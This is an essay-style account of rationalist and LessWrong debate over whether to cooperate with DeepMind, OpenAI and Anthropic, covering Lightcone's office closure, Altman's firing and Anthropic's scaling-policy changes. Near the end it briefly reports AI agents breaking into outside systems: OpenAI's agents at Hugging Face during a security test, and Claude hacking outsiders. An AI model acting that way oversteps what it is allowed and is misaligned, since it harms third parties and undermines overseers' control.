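# LessWrong and rationalist commentators on whether to treat AI labs as allies

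## How LessWrong's view of the AI companies changed in 2023

Since the early 2020s, writers on the web forum LessWrong and in related newsletters have disagreed about whether people who fear advanced AI should support the companies that build it, bargain with them or oppose them. Several of the companies' founders and many of their early staff came from the same circles as their critics, and for years both groups shared funders and offices and went to the same parties.

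LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason better, many of them around Berkeley, California. Rationalists have long worried that a machine much smarter than humans could destroy humanity. The site is run by Lightcone Infrastructure, a small non-profit headed by Oliver Habryka. In *Open Thread 282* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander counted Lightcone's projects as important infrastructure for both rationalists and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Established users' votes count for more, so karma shows what active members liked but isn't a survey of their beliefs. Rationalists overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. The EA Forum has a similar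 voting system, and much of the argument over whether to treat AI companies as allies took place on both sites.

The three AI companies, or labs, that matter most here are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it and later merged it with another research group to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit whose founders included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Dario Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They presented it as a more safety-minded company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable.

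All three companies had roots in worry about AI. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and OpenAI's founders presented their company as protection against dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to Alexander, most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in 2022 came from rationalists and effective altruists. In 2025 and 2026, people disputed whether LessWrong itself had been too friendly to OpenAI.

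### Alexander's case for cooperation

Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published in August 2022, was the clearest statement of the friendly position. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon worked on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace worked on fossil fuel safety, and everyone went to the same parties. He wrote that AI already worked like this. People doing capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, mixed freely with people trying to make them safe, and two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI.

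He took the case for hostility seriously. Many people in AI safety believed that nobody yet knew how to align a superintelligent machine and that the best hope was delay. On that view, they could copy environmentalists by showing mild disapproval of friends who took capabilities jobs and lobbying for rules strict enough to hold back the industry, as regulation had done to genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in America. He ruled out anything violent or illegal.

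Alexander still opposed it, mostly because of which companies it would hurt. He thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were the ones susceptible to shame, and that if they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. He described the choice as OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and said he had made up the first two dates. His argument depends heavily on the length of the delay. Four more years would help little if a careless company then got there first, but Alexander granted that thirty years might bring a revolution in alignment.

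Alexander's other reasons for not turning on the labs concerned what the safety side could lose. The labs paid for good safety teams and gave them the newest models to study. AI safety also had to recruit from ordinary AI researchers, who might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. And the companies might agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or even regulation that let only a few big firms work on the most advanced AI, and only slowly. He called the argument for turning on the labs "pretty slim". But he didn't have much of an alternative plan, and when he asked AI policy people what the plan was, they tended to tell him that somebody else was working on it.

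### Why Lightcone closed its offices

From August 2021 until March 2023, Lightcone ran a free office space in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and his Lightcone colleague Ben Pace published the internal messages in which they had explained the decision to close the space to the people who worked there.

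Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and partygoers. A bit over a hundred had more or less permanent access. Three research organisations (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) had their main office there, and the training programme SERI MATS brought in aspiring alignment researchers for months at a time. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000. Staff time added about $75,000 a year, for a total of roughly $1.4 million a year. One commenter arrived at $2.2 million by counting the yearly staff cost as monthly. Someone on the Lightcone side replied that money had little to do with the closure and that they had expected Open Philanthropy to keep paying.

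Habryka's main reason was that he had lost confidence in the network the offices served. He had assumed that rationalists, effective altruists and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and that anything that helped them grow was therefore worth doing. He now thought building up the network was likely enough to do harm that he could no longer justify the effort.

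The collapse of FTX in November 2022 had pushed Habryka further. The cryptocurrency exchange, which failed amid a massive fraud, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Lightcone had received $4 million from FTX's charitable fund that year. Habryka thought the fraud was unusual only in its scale. He thought much of the movement was similarly loose with honesty and similarly ready to excuse aggressive plans by their expected results.

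Habryka believed that the community's people and ideas had played a substantial part in founding all three labs, and that this had probably brought forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, by a good deal. He would have preferred a world with none of the labs, though he said he was quite uncertain. He also guessed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique from safety research that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, attracted a great deal of investment and perhaps started a race between Microsoft and Google.

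Habryka had a separate worry about Anthropic. He thought the company planned to do a lot of capabilities research, gain a say in decisions, and then behave better than everyone else once AI became dangerous. He did not call the plan doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, whose character he could judge only marginally better than that of the people who ran FTX. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as one more competitor in an arms race. His later, more detailed objections to Anthropic and to the funders of AI safety build on this argument.

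The shock of FTX's collapse does not explain all of this, because Habryka had written a longer list of doubts in October 2022, before the collapse and two months after Alexander's essay. He already thought the community should try to delay AI, and that a conflict with the companies would be worth it. He thought talk of AGI risk had made people more eager to build AGI, and that people worried about the risk had done a very substantial share of the building. He found much alignment research hard to tell apart from capabilities research, and suspected that researchers liked it that way because they could get credit from both camps. He also complained that influential people had asked him to delete posts or threaten their authors, in one case over a discussion of how OpenAI did not seem to take alignment very seriously. None of them had left a comment arguing the point. He acknowledged that some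 of his gloom might be ordinary alienation from a social scene that had become professional.

Pace agreed with the closure and also had practical complaints. Lightcone was also taking over a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and he would need to spend at least a fifth of each week at a second site to keep track of it. Running an office means committing to keep providing desks, which leaves little room to experiment. Few new projects had come out of the office except among people who already had a long history together.

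Pace was at least as harsh as Habryka about the wider network. OpenAI, Anthropic and FTX were among the main projects drawing on its resources, and he did not think the people who built them had put integrity or truth-seeking first. Meanwhile, older institutions he trusted more had closed or gone without support. He saw more and more newcomers who wanted an interesting, well-paid job. Pace wrote that Amodei had orders of magnitude more money and talent than anyone else in the alignment field, yet had barely explained his views and appeared, from a distance, "disastrously optimistic" about how easy alignment would be. Pace had also come to dislike his own admissions policy. Over the previous year, he had decided who got a desk mostly by their standing in the EA world, which he no longer thought meant much.

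Alexander and Habryka gave almost the same history of the labs. Alexander thought hostility would lose valuable ties to the labs, while Habryka thought those ties carried his own work to companies he wished did not exist.

### The replies

Several readers could not see what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with an office in Berkeley. One of the post's authors answered that a huge part of what the offices did was lead people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. This charge was much more direct than anything in the published messages, but the author did not say how many people had gone. Another Lightcone reply compared the offices to the recruiting department of a large firm, arguing that if the chief executive is stealing, the recruiters are still helping, however well their department runs.

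One long comment accepted that the community had been crucial to Anthropic but doubted that it had been crucial to OpenAI or DeepMind. The commenter wrote that saying some key players met at EA events was very different from saying OpenAI would not otherwise exist. For DeepMind, the commenter could recall only a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had accidentally convinced one of its founders to work on AGI. The commenter also remembered an atmosphere in the offices that discouraged speeding up AI, and asked how such a place would produce more labs. The objection seems fair, because the evidence for Anthropic is its founders, staff and early money, while the argument for OpenAI and DeepMind rests on guesses about what would have happened without the community.

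Guesses about how much the community had sped up AGI varied widely. In the LessWrong thread under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one commenter estimated around five years in expectation and was very angry about it. Another had the impression that Habryka suspected more than a decade. Someone replied that a speed-up that large had only about a 3% chance of being real, because hardware keeps getting cheaper and somebody would have tried the same things within ten years anyway.

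Another objection concerned how hard alignment is. A commenter who had cut his estimate of AI doom from 80% to between 1 and 10% argued that Lightcone's influence had been massive and positive, because ordinary trial and error in the labs would probably solve the problem, though he still thought that closing the offices was right. Another reader objected that an easy problem does not show that Lightcone helped with it. A third argued that if alignment is easy, each extra researcher the offices trained does more good than the faster progress does harm, but if it is very hard, the researchers achieve little and the faster progress still leaves less time. The verdict on the offices therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody in the thread could settle.

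Commenters in the thread also debated Habryka's claim that many alignment researchers mainly want to make their field look legitimate. A commenter called Thomas guessed that this was true of 10 to 20% of them. Habryka replied that he would put all of DeepMind's safety work in this category, though it was well-intentioned. Rohin Shah, who worked on that team, agreed that a good part of the work belonged there, especially his own, and defended that part as worth doing. But he called "all" "pretty wild" and listed projects that addressed the problem directly. Habryka said he had got the idea from talking to Shah, who thought Habryka had misunderstood him. Another reader suspected that Thomas and Habryka disagreed only because they were counting different people as part of the field.

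The closure may not have changed much in practice. One commenter believed that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same pool of funders. Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, a venue that hosts events, houses 10 to 20 permanent residents and mostly charges for its use. When a reader later asked how this fitted with the doubts of 2023, Lightcone answered that it could now choose whom to support.

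### Whether to take a job at a lab

The argument became personal because, if the labs do harm, the people who work there share responsibility for it. On 5 March 2023, in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee asked EA Forum readers to stop judging each other's choice of employer. Eevee had overheard someone at a party teasing a friend for working at a lab. Eevee argued that people take jobs for many reasons, some of them altruistic, that unsolicited advice rarely helps, and that the community should not split over safety strategies when nobody knows which will work. Many readers took this as a defence of capabilities work, so Eevee added a correction saying that the post was about safety staff at the labs.

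It ended on a score of –4, while Habryka's reply reached +60. He wrote that people have most of their effect on the world through their careers, so their careers ought to affect their standing. He knew of no career as harmful as work on cutting-edge AGI capabilities, and he did not want people who did it without a very good reason to remain members in good standing, though he was still open to trading with them. He also said that founding an organisation like OpenAI had substantially worse consequences than Bankman-Fried's fraud. The correction only partly changed his view. He thought companies were increasingly labelling jobs "AI safety" when the main result of the work was more revenue.

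Other replies criticized the labs less harshly but objected to the proposed rule almost as strongly. Larks thought it plausible that effective altruists inside the companies did a lot of good, since any successful path would need AI workers who worry about safety. But if they were endangering mankind, Larks argued, staying silent would be absurd, just as nobody waits for an invitation before telling a friend not to drive drunk. Levin pointed out that the same etiquette would have protected the staff of FTX, and suggested testing people's good faith by telling them politely that their work looks harmful and seeing how they answer. Søren Elverlin described an Anthropic developer at a party who put the chance of doom at 50%, worked on capabilities and did not seem to have thought much about safety, though he called this a single data point.

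Eevee's correction left open the harder case of people who really do work on safety. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024), Remmelt Ellen argued that they too do harm on balance when they work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He gave four reasons. First, safety researchers cannot catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Second, tools for inspecting and aligning models also help turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas. Third, competition can lead managers to reassign safety staff to commercial work after they join. Fourth, a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians. His only account from inside a company was a third-hand story that Google had pushed DeepMind safety researchers into product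 work, which he said he could not confirm.

Derek Shiller asked whether Ellen would prefer labs with no safety staff. Ellen answered that he would rather labs did not hire for nearly ceremonial roles. Shiller doubted that the roles were ceremonial, and thought even a powerless safety researcher was useful, because such a person learns what is going on and can leave a record of internal warnings. He also thought capabilities researchers who eat lunch every day with someone who is worried would probably take the worry more seriously.

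Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers service in the EA movement whose job board listed jobs at the labs. He had written to its staff in 2023, quoting Habryka's Lightcone messages about Anthropic, and they had removed one listing. Benjamin Hilton now replied for 80,000 Hours that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. The listings had accidentally lost their links to the organisation's article on the pros and cons of such jobs. Hilton's colleague Conor Barnes restored the links and removed one more listing.

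In a LessWrong comment on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one user argued that if a worried person turns down a safety job at an AI company, a less worried person will take it. The company will still get its safety-washing, and its culture will become less cautious. The commenter extended this argument to capabilities jobs, where a warning might carry more weight because it doesn't come from the safety department. Ellen replied that this reasoning considers only one applicant at a time. If 80,000 Hours and the rest of the movement publicly stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would learn that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. He would accept less talented recruits at the labs in exchange.

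Ellen's view depended on whether insiders would blow the whistle. If they exposed bad practice, he would have some hope that their presence at the labs did good on balance, but he knew of no researcher who had done so. The LessWrong commenter thought there was nothing yet to expose, since everyone knew the labs were pursuing AGI and the models of early 2024 could not threaten humanity. The commenter expected people to risk their careers when the danger was real. Ellen wanted disclosures well before that, for instance about copyrighted training data, because he expected the companies to be too entrenched to restrain by the time the danger was real.

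## Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI and Anthropic

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which some readers first found through his posts on Covid. He thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. His posts on AI are long, and most also appear on LessWrong. He quotes statements from companies, journalists and people on social media and answers each in turn, so the harshest sentences in a post are often quotations from other people.

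Mowshowitz mostly reacts to particular things the labs do, and he will thank a lab and condemn it in the same post. Alexander and Habryka, by contrast, argued over whether to stay on good terms with the labs at all.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors were entitled to do this because a non-profit controlled OpenAI and they had no duty to make money for investors. They gave Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, one minute's warning. By Monday, 505 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days, with a mostly new board.

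Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023) mostly lists what people knew by the Monday after the board removed Sam Altman. He thought the board had botched the removal and that if it had good reasons, it needed to share them. But he thought the people involved were doing their best with very different information, and he saw none of them as villains.

After the deal to bring Altman back, Mowshowitz took a side, describing a fight for control that Altman had started by trying to remove the director Helen Toner. His main evidence was a *New York Times* report of an email in which Altman said he had reprimanded Toner for co-writing a paper that rated Anthropic's safety efforts above OpenAI's. Mowshowitz acknowledged that no outsider knew why the board had acted. Some LessWrong readers asked why four directors, a majority of the six, had not simply appointed allies or backed Toner in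 public.

Better evidence came in 2025, when Keach Hagey reconstructed the events in the *Wall Street Journal*. By her account, which Mowshowitz went through in *OpenAI #12* (2025), Altman told the board that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner could find approval for only one. He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release. He also told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner gone, which McCauley had never said. Mowshowitz thought this lie alone justified the firing, because Altman had told it to gain control of the board that was supposed to supervise him.

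Much of this evidence came from two people. Sutskever had collected dozens of examples, largely supported by screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Mowshowitz presumed that Murati was also a source for Hagey's article. *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025) added details of a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but these details also came from Sutskever. Mowshowitz also asked Anthropic's Claude whether the firing was justified, and its answer was yes. A reader pointed out that a chatbot would probably answer yes to almost any question put that way.

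Mowshowitz insisted that Altman's firing had nothing to do with AI safety or effective altruism. Many investors and founders had blamed effective altruists for it and said it would permanently discredit worries about AI. Mowshowitz said the directors had acted over ordinary dishonesty, and that Altman's allies had spread the story about effective altruism.

Mowshowitz was just as harsh about Altman's later plan to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company and pay the non-profit for what it gave up. He wrote that the proposed payment was so low that the conversion could become the "greatest theft in human history". He put no figure on the loss there, so the charge is much less well supported than the one about lying to directors.

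### The safety staff leave OpenAI

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but a person from the team told *TechCrunch* that OpenAI often refused requests for a fraction of that.

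Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left in six months and thought the pattern was more worrying than any single resignation. He also asked three chatbots to name the most important safety people in OpenAI's history and found that over 70% of those named had left. That figure is much weaker evidence because it included people such as Amodei who had left years earlier.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They could not reveal that they had signed it, and if they refused, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety there, refused and gave up what he said was 85% of his family's net worth. A few months earlier, Remmelt Ellen had complained that he knew of no lab researcher who had exposed bad practice. The agreement was a good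 explanation for this, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz concluded that the silence of former employees no longer showed that nothing was wrong, and he applied this to everyone who had ever worked at OpenAI, including Amodei.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that former employees could contact him to fix it. Mowshowitz thanked him for admitting the problem, but wanted OpenAI to free all its former staff from the agreements, restore Kokotajlo's shares and let everyone take part in future share sales. He still thought the company could win back some trust, and presented these demands as a first step.

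A year later, Mowshowitz described the departures as a purge and complained that Altman had stopped talking about the worst dangers of AI. He still credited OpenAI with excellent safety staff and several strong documents, and ranked it below Anthropic but above DeepSeek, Meta and xAI for how responsibly it released its models.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place, and it had committed to pause training or delay release if they were not ready. The second version let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the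 US government to act.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to stop. The company would instead publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, seek outside review, and say which safeguards the whole industry should adopt. Mowshowitz published *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) on 1 April and said the only joke was on people who had believed the earlier versions. He noted that Anthropic was now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first unless its rivals explicitly agreed to hold back.

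Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic breaking its promise to pause because people had relied on it, Anthropic employees had privately described it as binding, and the company had benefited from that trust. He thought a company that breaks a promise for good reasons still has to answer for breaking it, and that the reversal would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He did not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would, and he thanked the company for announcing the change instead of quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

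It also reminded Mowshowitz of an earlier disappointment. He and others had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but by spring 2026 it plainly was. He therefore asked its staff to say they "intend" to do things, not that they are "committed" to them. But he promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time despite serious harm to itself.

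Holden Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made binding commitments. He said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy and help people agree on how dangerous the models were.

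The last of these hopes had not worked out. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this uncertainty to last a long time, and thought a company that stopped on its own in the meantime would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

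People generally took the next set of safeguards to require protecting Anthropic's models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach the capabilities that called for these safeguards. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security ready in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something that slowed it just as much. He did not think stopping would be good for safety if other companies carried on.

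Karnofsky's own history of the policy partly supports each side. He credited the policy with improving Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give forbidden help. Many busy teams had to cooperate to build these defences, and he believed they would not have reached the same standard without the policy. This supports Mowshowitz's fear that mere goals will not push the company hard enough. But when the next requirements looked impossible, Karnofsky found that the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on desperate measures, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive soon. A strict promise seems to have helped mainly when people thought they could keep it.

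Drake Thomas, who works on training models at Anthropic, also defended the new version. He thought the company might still pause alone if it judged that pausing would do good, although he did not think this very likely. He did not expect any leading AI company to pause solely because a policy like the first version required it to. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, Thomas conceded that he and other employees had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism. He also said that staff had been discussing something like version 3 since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it.

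The reversal led to an argument over who had predicted it. Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. A LessWrong commenter searched for an earlier statement of his to that effect and found none. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions at a 2024 conference, in a conversation with Anthropic staff that more than 30 people heard. The commenter agreed that those people should give him credit but saw little reason for anyone else to. Mowshowitz had better evidence of his foresight, since he had bet in a public prediction market that the policy would never force a pause.

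Another commenter doubted that any critic had proposed clearer thresholds at the time. One person replied that proposing them was never the critics' job, and that people building a potentially world-ending technology must either explain why it is safe or not build it.

### The leaked bill

In his April post, Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic blamed its change of plan on a lack of political will, though it had done little to create any. He argued that if competition was forcing the company to take risks, its leaders should have been saying so loudly for years.

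Amodei came much closer to this on 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*, Amodei wanted the industry to increase AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating with other companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching a global agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman promised within hours to do the same. Two days later, President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Karnofsky was right that political support was missing, at least in the White House, but Altman's response suggests that speaking up could still influence a rival.

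Then, in October, a draft federal bill leaked. Anthropic had given it to a few congressional offices, and it would have replaced many state AI safety laws with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the bill was a starting point for discussion and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. He thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this one in September.

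Cimino said that Anthropic supported overriding state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft let states keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and Cimino promised to clarify their remaining powers. Mowshowitz did not think the proposed federal standard was strong at all.

They disagreed most sharply about how the government should stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, supporting its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino compared this to how the government handles urgent workplace hazards, and said that such a great power needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously, but wanted officials to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He argued that a mistake with advanced AI might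 be permanent, and that even under the workplace law a court can issue an emergency order without first notifying the company. He suspected Anthropic was putting its business first.

Cimino also defended the bill's thresholds for serious risk, which Anthropic had taken from California law, but was willing to reconsider them. Mowshowitz said the thresholds had always been a compromise with industry and that events had since weakened industry's position. He cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

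### Calvin's nine complaints and Amodei's reply

The bill came last on a list of nine complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who asked what kind of company it really was. Mowshowitz (2026) set out all nine in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four were about speed: Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on speeding up AI research, and had Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about its safety rules, namely version 3 of the scaling policy and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding rules for models used only inside the company.

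The remaining complaints concerned how Anthropic dealt with the public and the government. It had told Congress that a faulty test setup, not bad goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and had later backed away from this claim. It had also said, after an agreement at the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place", and had circulated the bill.

Amodei answered in person and at length, which Mowshowitz called "amazingly great". Amodei said that companies as large as Anthropic should face harsh criticism basically every day, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility. He said the actions behind the four complaints about speed were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down.

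His main defence was the "race to the top", Anthropic's long-standing theory that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. He said this works far better when the company is at the frontier. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety against its own interests. It had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US Department of War.

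Some evidence supports the race to the top. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's policy had led OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own, and that laws in California and New York had then adopted the idea. Thomas said Meta and xAI also had such policies, but that the companies' policies varied in detail and in how well the companies kept them. But Anthropic's offer to stop when its safeguards fell short did not lead to a wider agreement to stop, and Anthropic has now withdrawn the offer. The theory also makes Anthropic hard to judge. If Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to do good, then chips, computing deals and faster research all become part of its safety strategy, and Calvin's first four complaints count as evidence that the plan is working.

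Mowshowitz accepted that the acts on Amodei's list required sacrifices and did not see them as schemes, though he thought other legitimate concerns had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. He concluded that the best company available can still not be good enough. He thought Anthropic could probably succeed if making AI safe mainly takes competent people who care about it, but that things looked grim for everyone if the problem is much harder, however Anthropic compared with its rivals.

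### Whether both companies get the same treatment

Mowshowitz credits both companies for individual acts. He thanked Altman for admitting that the exit agreements were wrong, and in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he called Amodei's essay of that name a "mild positive update on Anthropic". But he also judges the companies by their record. After the exit agreements, he was much more suspicious of OpenAI's promises, and after version 3, he told readers to give little weight to anything Anthropic said it would do later. He had more hope for stands that a company takes now, such as Anthropic's against the Department of War.

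Mowshowitz is gentler about the motives of Anthropic's leaders than about Altman's. In his account, Altman lies and grabs power, while Amodei and Karnofsky care about safety and make bad decisions under pressure. The evidence explains much of this difference. OpenAI hid its agreements with departing staff, and Altman allegedly lied to his directors, whereas Anthropic announced its reversal and Karnofsky defended it under his own name. But Mowshowitz's knowledge of Altman came largely from colleagues who had turned against Altman, and he had no comparable account from inside Anthropic's leadership.

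Anthropic arguably faces a higher standard of conduct than OpenAI. Mowshowitz blamed OpenAI mostly for things that would be wrong at any company, such as deceiving directors and silencing staff. He also blamed Anthropic for falling short of its own ideals and of what the danger requires. One reader of his post on version 3 had lost all faith in Anthropic's statements, but was distressed that the community punished Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for laughing at the idea of safety. Karnofsky similarly worried that anger over every change would make companies afraid to admit mistakes. Mowshowitz replied that this anger was exactly what had given the promises their force. He may be right, but a company that has promised very little has much less to fear from such anger.

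## Oliver Habryka on Anthropic's promises and the funders of AI safety

Since closing the Lightcone Offices, Oliver Habryka has had two main complaints. He thinks Anthropic won support with promises it did not keep. He also thinks the largest funder of AI safety became so protective of its reputation that it stopped funding much of the best work.

Habryka knows the funders well. Lightcone worked on two grant programmes, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, that helped Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, give away his money. But Habryka also has a stake in his claim that the funders have lost their way, because in 2024 Open Philanthropy cut its support for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. He said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed, which he had built to bring in donors besides Tallinn. He later wrote that Lightcone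 could not get any funding from Open Philanthropy.

### The promise not to push the frontier

The first complaint concerns a promise that Anthropic may never have made. In 2022, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art, because researchers need them to study the safety problems that matter, but that it should not race ahead or build bigger models than other organisations. Many supporters took this to mean that the company would never push the frontier of AI capabilities. One LessWrong commenter said that Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, sincerely believed Anthropic had an explicit policy against it. When the commenter raised this with several Anthropic employees at a happy hour, some answered that it had been more like the company's priorities at the time, and never an explicit commitment.

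The dispute intensified when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. One reader had understood the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as rules for a company that would stay at or behind the frontier. If the policy meant that Anthropic could now push the frontier whenever it judged this safe, the reader thought the company should have said so clearly. The reader also objected to Anthropic gaining money and staff from an ambiguous stance and then not being held to it.

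Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, reviewed the same evidence shortly before he started work at the company. He agreed that some early investors seemed to have come away believing Anthropic had made a commitment, and that its credibility had plausibly benefited. But he thought Anthropic had at times held back to its own real disadvantage, which suggested that its reluctance was genuine. In his view, benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. That seems right if the investors heard only a description of Anthropic's intentions. But if someone at Anthropic told them it was a firm policy, Anthropic broke a promise. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

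Habryka's complaint about the RSP is easier to assess. He had spoken to many Anthropic employees because he thought the company had broken its word on capabilities. Most of them disputed this, and in almost every conversation they pointed him to the RSP as an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to, in contrast to any vague promises about the frontier. He wrote that on more than a dozen occasions, employees told him the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Version 3 of the policy later dropped the general promise to pause.

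Habryka made these points in the LessWrong thread under Holden Karnofsky's post on version 3. He exempted Karnofsky, whose own comments on the policy he found clear and consistent over the years. Another reader disagreed and quoted an earlier report in which Karnofsky had described commitments to delay AI development "if needed". But the same report had suggested escape clauses in case a company without such commitments was close to building more capable models. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected these commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation.

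He was less convinced that Anthropic had misled people. He guessed there was some truth in the claim that people had relied on its promise, even in choosing their careers, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had acted on it. Habryka's dozen conversations partly address this, but they were private and he did not name the employees.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended his earlier statement that the old policy said clearly when Anthropic would pause. He argued that it had, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate matter. Habryka thought this missed the point, because a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, whether Anthropic paused would depend in the end on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. He wrote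 that staff should have described the policy as an internal document, published for transparency, that promised nothing.

One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, had written down what would make him resign. His list included a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and misleading the public about it. A reader later asked him why version 3 of the RSP did not count, and what would count if it didn't.

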